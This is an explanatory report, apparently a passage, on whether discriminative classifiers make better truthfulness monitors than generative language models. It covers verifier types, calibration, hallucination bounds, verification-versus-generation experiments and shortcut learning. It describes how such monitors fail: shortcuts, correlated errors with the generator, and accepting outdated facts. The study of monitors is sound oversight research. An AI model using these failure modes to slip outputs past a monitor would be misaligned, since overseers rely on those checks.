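# Whether discriminative models make better truthfulness monitors than the generative models they check

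## What a discriminative monitor is, and the argument for using one

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of its sentences are false, and these read as smoothly as the true ones. Developers therefore often use a second model, the *monitor*, to check the first, the *generator*. For instance, an airline's chatbot might draft a reply about refund rules, and a monitor might give the draft a truthfulness score of 0.31 before the customer sees it.

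A monitor can be a language model that writes out its reasons and then a verdict. It can also be a classifier, trained to sort true claims from false ones, that returns only a number. The second kind is called *discriminative*, and the argument for preferring it is older than language models.

### The models and their formulas

A **discriminative model** learns the probability of a label y given an input x, written p(y|x). Given the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia", it might return 0.97 for the label "true". It learns how such sentences come to be written only where that helps predict the label.

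A **generative model** learns the distribution of the data, p(x). A generative language model gives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" a far higher probability than the same words shuffled. It may also give a fairly high probability to "Sydney is the capital of Australia", since people write that.

A **generative classifier** uses generative models to do a classifier's job. It learns p(x|y), the probability of the input given each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

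p(true|x) = p(x|true) p(true) / [p(x|true) p(true) + p(x|false) p(false)]

If true and false claims are equally common, and a sentence is three times as probable among true claims as among false ones, a generative classifier gives it a 0.75 probability of being true. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built a generative classifier for text by putting a special label token at the start of every training passage. To classify a new passage, the model computes the passage's probability under each label and picks the label that gives the highest probability.

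A **contrastive model** learns to match pairs. It gives each pair a similarity s(u,v), and training raises the share that the right partner v takes among a batch of candidates:

exp(s(u,v)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(u,vⱼ)/τ)

Here τ is a constant that sets how sharply the model separates the candidates. A photograph of a dog should end up closer to "a dog on a beach" than to "a bowl of soup".

The **instruction-tuned generator** is the model under inspection. Developers take a generative language model and train it further on requests paired with good responses. For a question q and an answer a made of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, it computes

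p(a|q) = p(a₁|q) × p(a₂|q,a₁) × p(a₃|q,a₁,a₂) × …

and training raises this product for the good responses. Asked for the capital of Australia, it should put most of its probability on "Canberra".

That last formula has the same form as p(y|x), so the generator is in a sense a conditional model too. But it predicts a whole text out of an enormous number of possible texts, while the discriminative monitor predicts one of two labels.

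### Objective, output and architecture

Researchers use "discriminative" for more than one property, which causes a good deal of confusion. The word can describe the training objective (what the training rewards) or the form of the output (a number or a text). Both can vary independently of each other and of the architecture, though readers tend to assume that a discriminative monitor must be a small special-purpose network.

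*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models that score other models' answers, defines a discriminative scorer as one that outputs only a number. Developers usually build one by replacing the layer of an ordinary language model that predicts the next token with a linear layer that outputs a single value, so nearly all of its weights may come from generative training. The survey also counts as discriminative a score that doesn't use such a layer, which is the log of the ratio of the probability a language model gives a text after fine-tuning to the probability it gave the same text before. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes discriminative verifiers by their training, as supervised classification, but also uses the word when it sorts verifiers by output.

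A monitor can also be trained on both discriminative and generative objectives. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) describes one of the best-known discriminative monitors, a verifier trained to give the probability that a solution to a school maths problem is correct. The verifier was also trained to predict the next token, as the generator is, and this worked better than training on correctness alone.

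A model's architecture is the least useful guide to whether it is discriminative or generative. As *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) points out, the same language model, with the same weights, can both sample new text and compute the probability of text it is given. Applying a threshold to that probability turns the model into a classifier, a construction that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses in its proofs.

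A language model fine-tuned to answer "Is this correct?" is the hardest case to classify as discriminative or generative. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a model to read a problem, a candidate solution and that question, and then predict a single token, "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability of "Yes". The model's loss is −log p(Yes) for a correct solution and −log p(No) for an incorrect one. For a scalar verifier, which outputs a score r between 0 and 1, the corresponding losses are −log r and −log(1 − r). The difference is that the yes/no model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, while the scalar verifier produces only one number. The yes/no model is therefore trained by next-token prediction, but its purpose is classification. Zhang and colleagues call it generative, which describes both its form and its purpose when they add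 a second loss term for writing correct solutions, as they do by default, but only its form when they leave that term out.

*Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls a model pseudo-generative if it is trained by next-token prediction on text x followed by its label y. Such a model learns p(x) and then p(y|x), but never p(x|y).

The table places six monitors on these properties.

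| Monitor | What training rewards | What comes out | What it is built from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar verifier | The right label, correct or incorrect; sometimes next-token prediction as well | One number | A language model with a linear layer in place of its text output |
| Yes/no token readout | The right next token, "Yes" or "No"; or nothing beyond ordinary language-model training | Probability of "Yes" | An unaltered language model |
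| Written-out judge | Good written checks that end in the right verdict; or nothing extra | A text, then a verdict or a probability | An unaltered language model |
| Probe | The right label | One number | A small, usually linear classifier on the generator's internal activations |
| Contrastive scorer | Matching pairs close together, mismatched pairs far apart | A similarity | One or more encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of numbers |
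| Generative classifier | The text itself, given its label | One likelihood per label, which Bayes' rule turns into a probability | A language model with label tokens |

"Nothing extra" in the table refers to prompting an off-the-shelf language model to assess an answer, known as LLM-as-a-judge. A trained judge that writes out its checks can also run several times on the same answer. Zhang and colleagues sample 32 written checks and average the probability of "Yes" across them. A scalar verifier gives the same number every time, so running it again doesn't help.

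Readouts and probes are also similar. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic took two scores from the same language models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). P(True) is a token readout, the probability the model gives that an answer it has proposed is true. P(IK), for "I know", comes from a classification layer added on top of the model and estimates, before any answer exists, whether the model will get the question right. A probe works much like that added layer, but training it leaves the generator's own weights unchanged.

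Contrastive scorers are best known for images and captions, but the method can also be applied to text. Yamada and Arase (2025) added a contrastive loss to a small text classifier. The loss pulls summaries and other outputs towards the input they are faithful to and pushes away outputs with invented content.

### Correct, supported, honest

A truthfulness monitor needs a definition of "truthful", and three are in use. A statement is *correct* if it agrees with the facts, *supported* if it agrees with a given source, and *honest* if it agrees with what the speaker believes.

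A generator asked to summarize a 1995 encyclopedia article might write, "The solar system has nine planets." The article fully supports this sentence, but the claim is no longer correct because astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006. The sentence is honest as a report of the article. As a statement about the solar system, it contradicts the generator's own answer, since any current language model will say there are eight planets when asked directly. The sentence should therefore pass a monitor that compares the summary with the article but fail one that checks facts.

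Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, built this distinction into their training data. One annotator marked whether each sentence of an answer agreed with the supporting documents, and then another, who could consult web searches and reference works, marked whether it was factually correct. One of the four resulting categories is "faithful but incorrect", which the paper attributes to inaccurate or outdated sources. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of agents that answer questions about company data, also scores faithfulness and correctness separately. Under its scoring, a response that admits to missing evidence can be faithful but still count as incorrect if the question had an answer.

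*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) gives the standard account of honesty. It calls a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. Truthfulness can be checked against the world, but checking honesty requires a definition of what a machine believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) offers a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. A lie is then a statement that differs from that belief, made so that somebody will accept it. Whether a model is honest therefore doesn't depend on whether its beliefs are correct.

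Papers use these terms differently, which matters when comparing their results. This report uses "correct" for what Evans and colleagues call "truthful", and "supported" for what Ma and colleagues call "faithful". *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), which studies generators that cite retrieved documents, uses "correctness" to mean that the cited document supports the statement, while "faithfulness" also requires that the generator actually relied on that document. A monitor with high "correctness" in that sense could pass the claim that there are nine planets every time.

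### Flagging, ranking and veto

What a score has to be good for depends on what happens next.

*Flagging* marks an answer so that a person can decide what to do with it. A hospital whose staff have time to reread only 2% of its machine-written summaries might flag the 2% with the lowest scores. The scores then need to rank the worst summaries lowest across the whole set, but it doesn't matter whether the lowest score is 0.4 or 0.04.

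*Ranking* compares several answers to the same question. In best-of-N selection, the generator writes N candidates and the monitor picks the one with the highest score; Cobbe and colleagues used 100 candidates per problem. Ranking is less demanding than flagging because only the order of scores within one question matters. Some scorers are trained only to rank. The common Bradley–Terry loss uses pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and equals −log σ(R(better) − R(worse)), where R is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it.

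A *veto* blocks any answer whose score falls below a fixed threshold. Kadavath and colleagues tested this on trivia, arithmetic, code and other tasks, and accuracy rose when they kept only the questions on which the model gave its own answer a P(True) above 0.5. A veto needs scores with an absolute meaning that stays the same from one question to the next. The Bradley–Terry scorer has no natural threshold, because all its scores can shift by 5 without any penalty in training.

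### The classical result

The debate over discriminative and generative training is decades older than language models, and its central reference is Ng and Jordan's *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001). At the time, most researchers thought discriminative classifiers were almost always preferable. Ng and Jordan quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's argument that one should solve the classification problem directly instead of solving a more general problem first. By this reasoning, a model that only has to spot false sentences doesn't need to learn what they look like in every detail.

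Ng and Jordan compared two simple methods that both draw a linear boundary between classes. Logistic regression is discriminative and fits all its weights jointly to predict the label. Naive Bayes is generative, and for each label it counts how often each feature occurs, treats the features as independent, and applies Bayes' rule.

With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because both converge on a linear boundary and logistic regression converges on the best one.

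With limited data the picture changes. For n yes/no features, naive Bayes has to estimate about 2n frequencies, each by simple counting. With m training examples, the chance that any one estimate is off by more than ε shrinks exponentially, roughly as exp(−ε²m). The chance that at least one of the 2n is off is then at most 2n times that, and to keep it small m has to grow only with the logarithm of n. Logistic regression needs a number of examples on the order of n itself. Going from a thousand features to a million multiplies the requirement by a thousand for logistic regression and by about two for naive Bayes. (The argument needs a further condition, that few cases lie close to the boundary, where small errors in the estimates could flip the prediction. This tends to hold when many of the features carry information about the label.)

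So the generative classifier should do better at first, and the discriminative one should overtake it as the training data grow. Ng and Jordan ran both methods on 15 datasets and found this pattern in most of them. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, but most of those datasets were too small to show whether it eventually would.

It is disputed how widely the result holds. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, questioned the two regimes using simulations and further data. *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) again found that generative models had an advantage with small datasets, this time in neural networks. Kasa and colleagues then tested transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on nine text-classification datasets. In the smallest networks, which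 had a single layer, only the discriminative classifier kept improving with more data, and the generative models had no lead even when examples were few. In twelve-layer networks, the generative models did lead when examples were few. With plenty of data, however, a pseudo-generative model performed best, which the classical result does not predict. This model learns to fill in hidden words and treats the label as one of them. All these networks were trained from scratch, whereas nearly every monitor in use today starts from a language model already trained on a large part of the internet. The theory gives some reason to expect discriminative training to help when labels are plentiful, but it supports little beyond that.

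### The argument in four premises

The case for a discriminative monitor combines four claims, which different papers tend to make separately.

1. *Checking is easier than producing.* Cobbe and colleagues give this as a reason to train verifiers at all, calling verification a simpler task than generation in general. If it holds, a monitor can be reliable where the generator isn't, and perhaps smaller and cheaper too. The premise supports every monitor in the table, the written-out judge included.

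2. *Training on true/false labels teaches what makes claims true.* This is Vapnik's advice applied to truth. A generator learns to write what people write, misconceptions and all, while a classifier has only the label to aim at. The premise requires that the classifier pick up the thing that makes the label right, and not a shortcut, meaning some other feature that happens to go along with the label in the training data.

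3. *The score can be read as a probability, so a veto threshold can be set.* A developer who will tolerate a 10% chance of error in any single answer could then block everything below 0.9. For this the monitor has to have calibration: among the claims it scores at 80%, about 80% must be true.

4. *The monitor's mistakes differ from the generator's.* Suppose the generator gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and the monitor fails to notice one false answer in five. If the two sets of mistakes have nothing to do with each other, about 2 wrong answers get through. If the monitor goes wrong on exactly the questions that mislead the generator, all 10 can get through, however well the monitor did on a test set of somebody else's errors.

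## Whether checking a claim is easier than producing it

A completed sudoku takes a minute to check, though it may have taken an hour to solve. Puzzles like this are much of the reason Premise 1 is appealing, and reasoning problems resemble them up to a point. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats a solution as a path of deductions from a starting point to a conclusion. Generating a solution requires finding a complete, coherent path, while verifying one only requires checking that each step follows.

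*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested this on open-ended maths problems. Three language models checked their own solutions step by step, and human annotators decided which steps were correct. All three models judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right when solving the problems. But this is a weak comparison, because a checker that approved every step would be right about exactly the steps the generator got right, and so would tie with it.

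A claim such as "Refunds are available for 30 days" has no steps to check, so someone who doesn't know the airline's rules can't tell whether it is true by examining it more closely. Premise 1 needs a different argument for claims like this.

### The Is-It-Valid reduction

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* connects producing and checking with an inequality. (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version in *Nature*, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.)

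All plausible statements fall into either a set V of valid statements or a set E of errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. The generator learns from training text with distribution p, which is assumed to contain no errors. After training, it gives each statement x a probability p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

Now set up a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid statements drawn from p. The other half are errors, with every error in E equally likely to come up. To use the generator as the classifier, count a statement as valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. (A generator that produced nothing but errors, all equally often, would give each of them a probability of exactly 1/|E|.) Write err_iiv for the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong. Then

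err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between how often the generator produces statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text. It measures a weak form of calibration, which concerns the generator's probabilities for texts, not a monitor's scores. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if the generator produced above-threshold statements too often, scaling all their probabilities down slightly would reduce the training loss. Later training for other goals can increase δ again.

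The proof looks separately at the two ways the classifier can go wrong.

If the classifier accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the generator produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. So wrongly accepted errors add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Suppose instead that the classifier rejects valid statements, and that these make up a share m of the test. Half of the test comes from the training text, so these statements make up 2m of that text. The generator must then put at least 2m − δ of its own output below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least 2m − δ − |V|/|E|, consists of errors. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

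A generator with few errors and a small δ is therefore already a good classifier. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the intuition that producing a valid answer implicitly requires answering "Is this valid?" for every candidate. In this sense, producing is at least as hard as checking, as premise 1 requires.

The factor of two doesn't necessarily show that checking is easier, because it can come from guessing alone. A student who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will get about 40% wrong on open questions with many possible answers, but only 20% wrong on a balanced true/false test, where half of the guesses will be right.

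Is-It-Valid also differs from a monitor's real work because its errors are random, whereas a monitor has to deal with the errors its generator makes. The generator tends to give these errors a high probability, and the threshold classifier accepts anything with a high probability.

### Facts without a pattern

Birthdays show what the inequality implies for facts nobody can work out. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. "I don't know" also counts as valid, so |V|/|E| is 2/364 per question, or about half a percentage point.

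The generator can learn a birthday only if the training text contains it. The paper estimates how often a birthday will be new to the generator with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of examples that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the probability that the next example will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of further birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays the generator hasn't seen. If it gives dates for these people as often as the training text does, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, so its expected error rate is at least about 20%.

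The full theorem says that, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once, |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question, and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20% and N at 100 million, the second and third terms take off about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves 18% minus δ. The bound is also close to the best possible. A generator that memorizes every birthday it has seen and picks a random date for the others has an error rate of about 20%.

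Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier bound of this kind for generators that receive no prompt. They note that it gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear many times in the training text, or on systematic facts such as 572 < 120523.

A generator can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. If it outputs "I don't know" about everyone absent from its training data, it makes no errors but has a large δ. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that miscalibration helps only in this form. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, any model that puts probability on statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing unseen statements. The proof assumes that, given the training data, all unseen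 statements are equally likely to be true.

That assumption limits a monitor just as much. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, no score computed from the same training data can separate the true ones from the false ones.

A lemma in the appendix of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that a classifier with no information about an unseen person's birthday has an expected error of exactly one half, whichever dates it accepts. The test for that person gives the right date half the weight and splits the other half evenly among the 364 wrong dates, so each wrong date has a weight of 1/728. Because the classifier has no information about the birthday, the date can be treated as drawn at random after the classifier is finished, which gives each date a 1/365 probability of being right. Rejecting a date is a mistake only if the date is right, so it adds 1/365 × 1/2 = 1/730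 to the expected error. Accepting a date is a mistake only if the date is wrong, so it adds 364/365 × 1/728, which is also 1/730. Over 365 dates, this adds up to one half.

That calculation doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained, so switching to a discriminative objective cannot help, but evidence that the generator didn't have, such as a staff directory or a search result, can. Similarly, Kalai and Vempala's argument doesn't cover errors in summaries and translations that contradict the source document, because a check against the source can filter them out.

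### What labelled falsehoods add

The Is-It-Valid task supplies labelled errors to learn from. Without them, checking can be harder than producing.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied a detector that receives an endless stream of only true statements and can ask whether the generator could produce a given statement. After finitely many steps, it must settle on the correct answer to whether the generator ever produces a falsehood. They proved that this is possible only when the detector could also work out the entire set of true statements from true examples, which classical results show is rarely possible. Producing new true statements is much easier. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already proved that it is always possible in this setting, provided there are infinitely many truths to produce.

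A toy case shows why. Suppose that every negative number counts as "true", and so does every positive number up to some unknown limit, or possibly every positive number. Producing new true numbers is easy, because the negative ones are always true. Suppose also that the generator can output any number except zero, and that the detector sees a stream of true numbers in which the largest so far is 10. The limit may be 10, in which case the generator makes errors, or 11 may still be to come. An adversary can wait until the detector concludes that the generator makes errors, then reveal 11, wait again, reveal 12, and so on forever. Every positive number is then true, so the detector has been wrong infinitely often. If the stream also included false numbers labeled as false, the detector could wait for one that the generator can produce.

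Karbasi and colleagues prove that labelled true and false examples make detection possible for every countable collection of candidate "worlds", though the proof sets no limit on how many examples it takes. This supports training monitors on true/false labels. But the labels help because they carry information, and a generator can learn from them too. Karbasi and colleagues present the result as an argument for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains generators.

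### Learned earlier and forgotten later

Under the theory, a model could recognize a fact that it can't produce, much as people recognize names they can't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested for this in *The Future of Facts*, using invented facts to control exactly what each model had read.

Researchers wrote 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One fact was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Each fact came in ten paraphrases. The researchers trained two models from each of four open families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on these sentences, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. The training data contained no questions or true/false labels.

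They then measured two things. The first, U_G, is the average probability that the model produces the right answer to an open question. The second is its accuracy at checking proposed answers:

U_V = (1 − α) × P(accepts a right answer) + α × P(rejects a wrong answer)

Here α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. Davidson and colleagues set it to 0.5, so guessing gives a score of 50%. They also define a corrected score that subtracts the larger of α and 1 − α, which is the score for always giving the more common verdict.

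All eight models could verify facts before they could produce them. At some stages of training, a model verified facts with accuracy well above chance but almost never produced them. That accuracy was too high to come from learning some facts fully and guessing on the rest. The gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss did not indicate when the gap opened or closed.

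Davidson and colleagues next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and then stabilised, at a higher level in the larger models.

The last experiment is the most worrying for anyone building a monitor. The researchers changed the answers to the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models began producing the new answers, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the new and old answers. The training data included no statement that the old answers were now wrong. If an airline changed its refund window from 30 days to 14 and updated its chatbot this way, the chatbot could give customers the new rule and still approve the old one when asked to check it.

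### GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Commercial models don't allow this kind of control, so Davidson and colleagues used facts that people write about to different degrees. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models for S&P 500 closing prices, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the verification questions, they altered the true values slightly, for example by changing a basketball score by up to ten points.

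For old and obscure facts, the models could neither produce nor verify the answer. With more coverage, verification improved first, and for well-covered facts the models did well at both. (An earlier test by Song and colleagues had found no gap on trivia questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had simply seen those facts often enough.)

The table gives averages over the three datasets, with the models set to low reasoning effort. The last column, 2·U_V − 1, is the share of facts a model would have to know to reach its checking accuracy if it flipped a coin for the rest.

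| Model | Produces the right answer (U_G) | Accepts right answers | Rejects wrong answers | Checking accuracy (U_V) | 2·U_V − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
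| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

On average, these models did about as well at checking as the student who knows some of the answers and guesses the rest. For every model except nano, the last column is within 0.05 of the first. GPT 5.4 scored 73% at checking and 45% at producing, but guessing could account for most of that difference.

Checking seems easier than producing for some facts, though averages can hide the gap. On NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 84%. If it only guessed when it didn't know the score, it would have to know 68% of the scores to reach that accuracy. Partial memory may explain the difference, since a model that roughly remembers a game can reject some wrong scores without knowing the right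 one.

A monitor with 84% accuracy can be less useful than that figure suggests when few scores are wrong. If only 10% of the scores it checks are wrong, the same acceptance and rejection rates would give it an accuracy of about 81%, below the 90% from approving everything. It would still catch most of the wrong scores, but it would also reject a fifth of the right ones.

Davidson and colleagues found that raising the models' reasoning effort from low to medium didn't fix this. The models produced hardly any more right answers. GPT 5.4 accepted more right answers (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer wrong ones (61%, down from 64%). GPT 5.4 mini rejected 43% of wrong answers, down from 54%. Several of the models sometimes declined to produce an answer they were unlikely to get right, but none ever declined to verify an answer.

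A milder form of the problem with updated facts appeared when the researchers asked the models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The models were worse at rejecting a wrong song if it had held that rank in a nearby week, especially the week just before or after.

### A separate step or a separate model

All of these gaps appeared inside generative models. Davidson and colleagues used the same weights to produce answers and to check them, and they gave the models the invented facts only as ordinary text. The results support asking the model that wrote an answer, or another generative model, to check it afterward. They don't show that anyone needs to train a discriminative model to do this. In some settings a model can provably learn to verify without learning to generate, but that is a different finding from the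 gap measured here.

Evidence for separate training would have to show that learning to judge answers teaches a model something that learning to produce them does not. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training on maths problems in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They used reinforcement learning to train two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One version was rewarded for solving problems, and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right, on batches with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

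Both versions then judged solutions written by another model. After training to solve problems, the smallest model was correct 46% of the time, no better than before any of this training. After training to judge, it was correct 62% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 55% and 66%, and the largest scored 68.8% and 69.5%, so the advantage of training to judge almost disappeared at the largest size. Three sizes from one model family are too few to establish a trend, but these results give little reason to expect a large benefit in bigger models.

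Training to judge also improved the models' own solutions. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the models trained only to judge solved 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of problems, from smallest to largest, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for those trained to solve problems. The largest judge-trained model used about a quarter as much text per problem as its solve-trained counterpart. For the smallest model, matching the results of training to solve is a modest achievement, because that training had added little. With majority voting over sampled answers, the untrained model already scored 52.2% on MATH500, compared with 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge.

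Chen and colleagues got the best average results by alternating between the two kinds of training, which raised the largest model to 40.3%. Mixing both kinds into every training step worked less well, at 37.2%. They tested only small models and only mathematics, where a program can label each solution by comparing its final answer with a reference. Their judges were language models that could reason in text before giving a verdict. The experiment therefore supports rewarding a model for correct verdicts, but leaves open whether a model that outputs only a score would learn as much from the same labels.

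## Which kind of training learns shortcuts

A "true" or "false" label shows whether a classifier's verdict was right, but not which feature of the text should have decided it. Suppose an airline trains a monitor on old chatbot replies, and 95% of the correct replies quote a clause number from the company's rules but only 5% of the false ones do. A classifier that checks only for clause numbers will be 95% accurate on similar replies, but it will approve any false reply that quotes one. Premise 2, that training on true/false labels teaches what makes claims true, fails if classifiers learn shortcuts like this one instead.

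### Verdicts from half the input

The best-known case in text comes from natural language inference, a task close to checking a claim against a source. A classifier reads two sentences, a source and a hypothesis, and decides whether the source entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. For each source sentence, they were asked to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

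Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs of the hypothesis, although judging a hypothesis should require reading the source. The classifier got 67% of SNLI right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it got about 53% right, against a baseline of 35%.

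The workers' habits explain this. One worker contradicted a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she was not taking money for any of them. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. So did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many captions described dogs.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets with a neural network, which did clearly better on six than always guessing the most common label. Some giveaways went beyond single words. In one dataset, researchers had made false hypotheses by automatically swapping a word, which often broke the grammar, and the network seems to have learned that bad grammar means "not entailed". In another, it correctly guessed that "Experts were sentient" was true and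 "The campaign was sentient" was false. Those guesses draw on general knowledge, which a monitor for correctness needs but a monitor for support shouldn't rely on, because the source may contradict common knowledge.

Classifiers that saw both sentences seem to have used the giveaways too. Gururangan and colleagues split the test data into an easy part, which their source-blind classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93% on the easy part of SNLI and 73% on the hard part. The hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. The model had learned something about inference, since 73% is far above chance, but its overall score of 86.5% overstated how much.

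Cleaning the data is hard. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make "no" a sign of the other two labels. Balancing the labels would be better, but some combinations of word and label are very rare. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts only 1,521 entailed hypotheses with a negation word among 206,175 MultiNLI training examples, and notes that standard models tend to do worst on neutral hypotheses with negation.

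Researchers are still working on how to reduce shortcut learning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that every example containing "nobody is" was labeled a contradiction. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight in training to examples that a model can classify without seeing the source, which raised accuracy on SNLI by 0.2 percentage points. We can't tell from that figure whether the method works, because a model can use the same shortcut to score well on ordinary test data.

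A monitor with this habit might reject "No refunds are available after 30 days" because of its first word. (Contrastive models tend to make the opposite mistake and ignore "no" altogether.)

### Why training stops at the shortcut

A discriminative classifier's loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the right label. Training on the example corrects the classifier's score in proportion to 1 − p, so the classifier learns almost nothing from examples it already gets right with high confidence.

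At the start, p is 0.5 for every reply, so 100 of the airline's replies together exert a pull of 100 × 0.5 = 50 towards any feature that always agrees with the label. If the classifier first learns to look for clause numbers, which are easy to spot, it might give p = 0.95 to the 95 replies where this works and p = 0.05 to the five where it doesn't. The pull towards the real feature is then 95 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.95 = 9.5, less than a fifth of what it was. Half of that comes from the five exceptions, which a large network can memorize. Once it has memorized them and become more confident about the other 95, the pull drops to almost nothing.

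Li and colleagues measured this on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or not toxic. They compared a minority of examples where the shortcut fails, toxic comments about Black people, with the majority, where it works. In the discriminative model, the gradient (the size of the correction) from the majority examples quickly vanished, while the gradient from the minority examples started high but eventually decayed too. Probes also learn from labels and can learn shortcuts.

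### Modelling the whole input

The generative classifier in the same experiment behaved differently. Its gradients were about the same size for both groups, and they grew slightly during training. The model's loss on a comment x with label y is

−log p(x|y) = −[log p(x₁|y) + log p(x₂|x₁,y) + …]

A feature that reveals the label doesn't bring this loss close to zero, because the model still has to predict all the other words. A true/false monitor of this kind would need to run twice per claim, once with each label.

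Li and colleagues also built generative image classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The classifier adds random noise to an image many times, has the model remove the noise given each possible label, and picks the label that lets the model do this most accurately.

They tested the method on five benchmarks in which a shortcut from the training data stops working. They trained all classifiers from scratch and chose their settings using only ordinary validation data, since a developer rarely knows in advance which shortcut will fail. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Shifted" means the lowest-accuracy group of examples, except for Camelyon17, where it means images from a hospital that supplied no training images.

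| Benchmark | Task | What changes | Standard, ordinary data | Standard, shifted | Generative, ordinary data | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | The background no longer matches the bird | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Blond men, rare in training | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour in a tissue image or not | A new hospital | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
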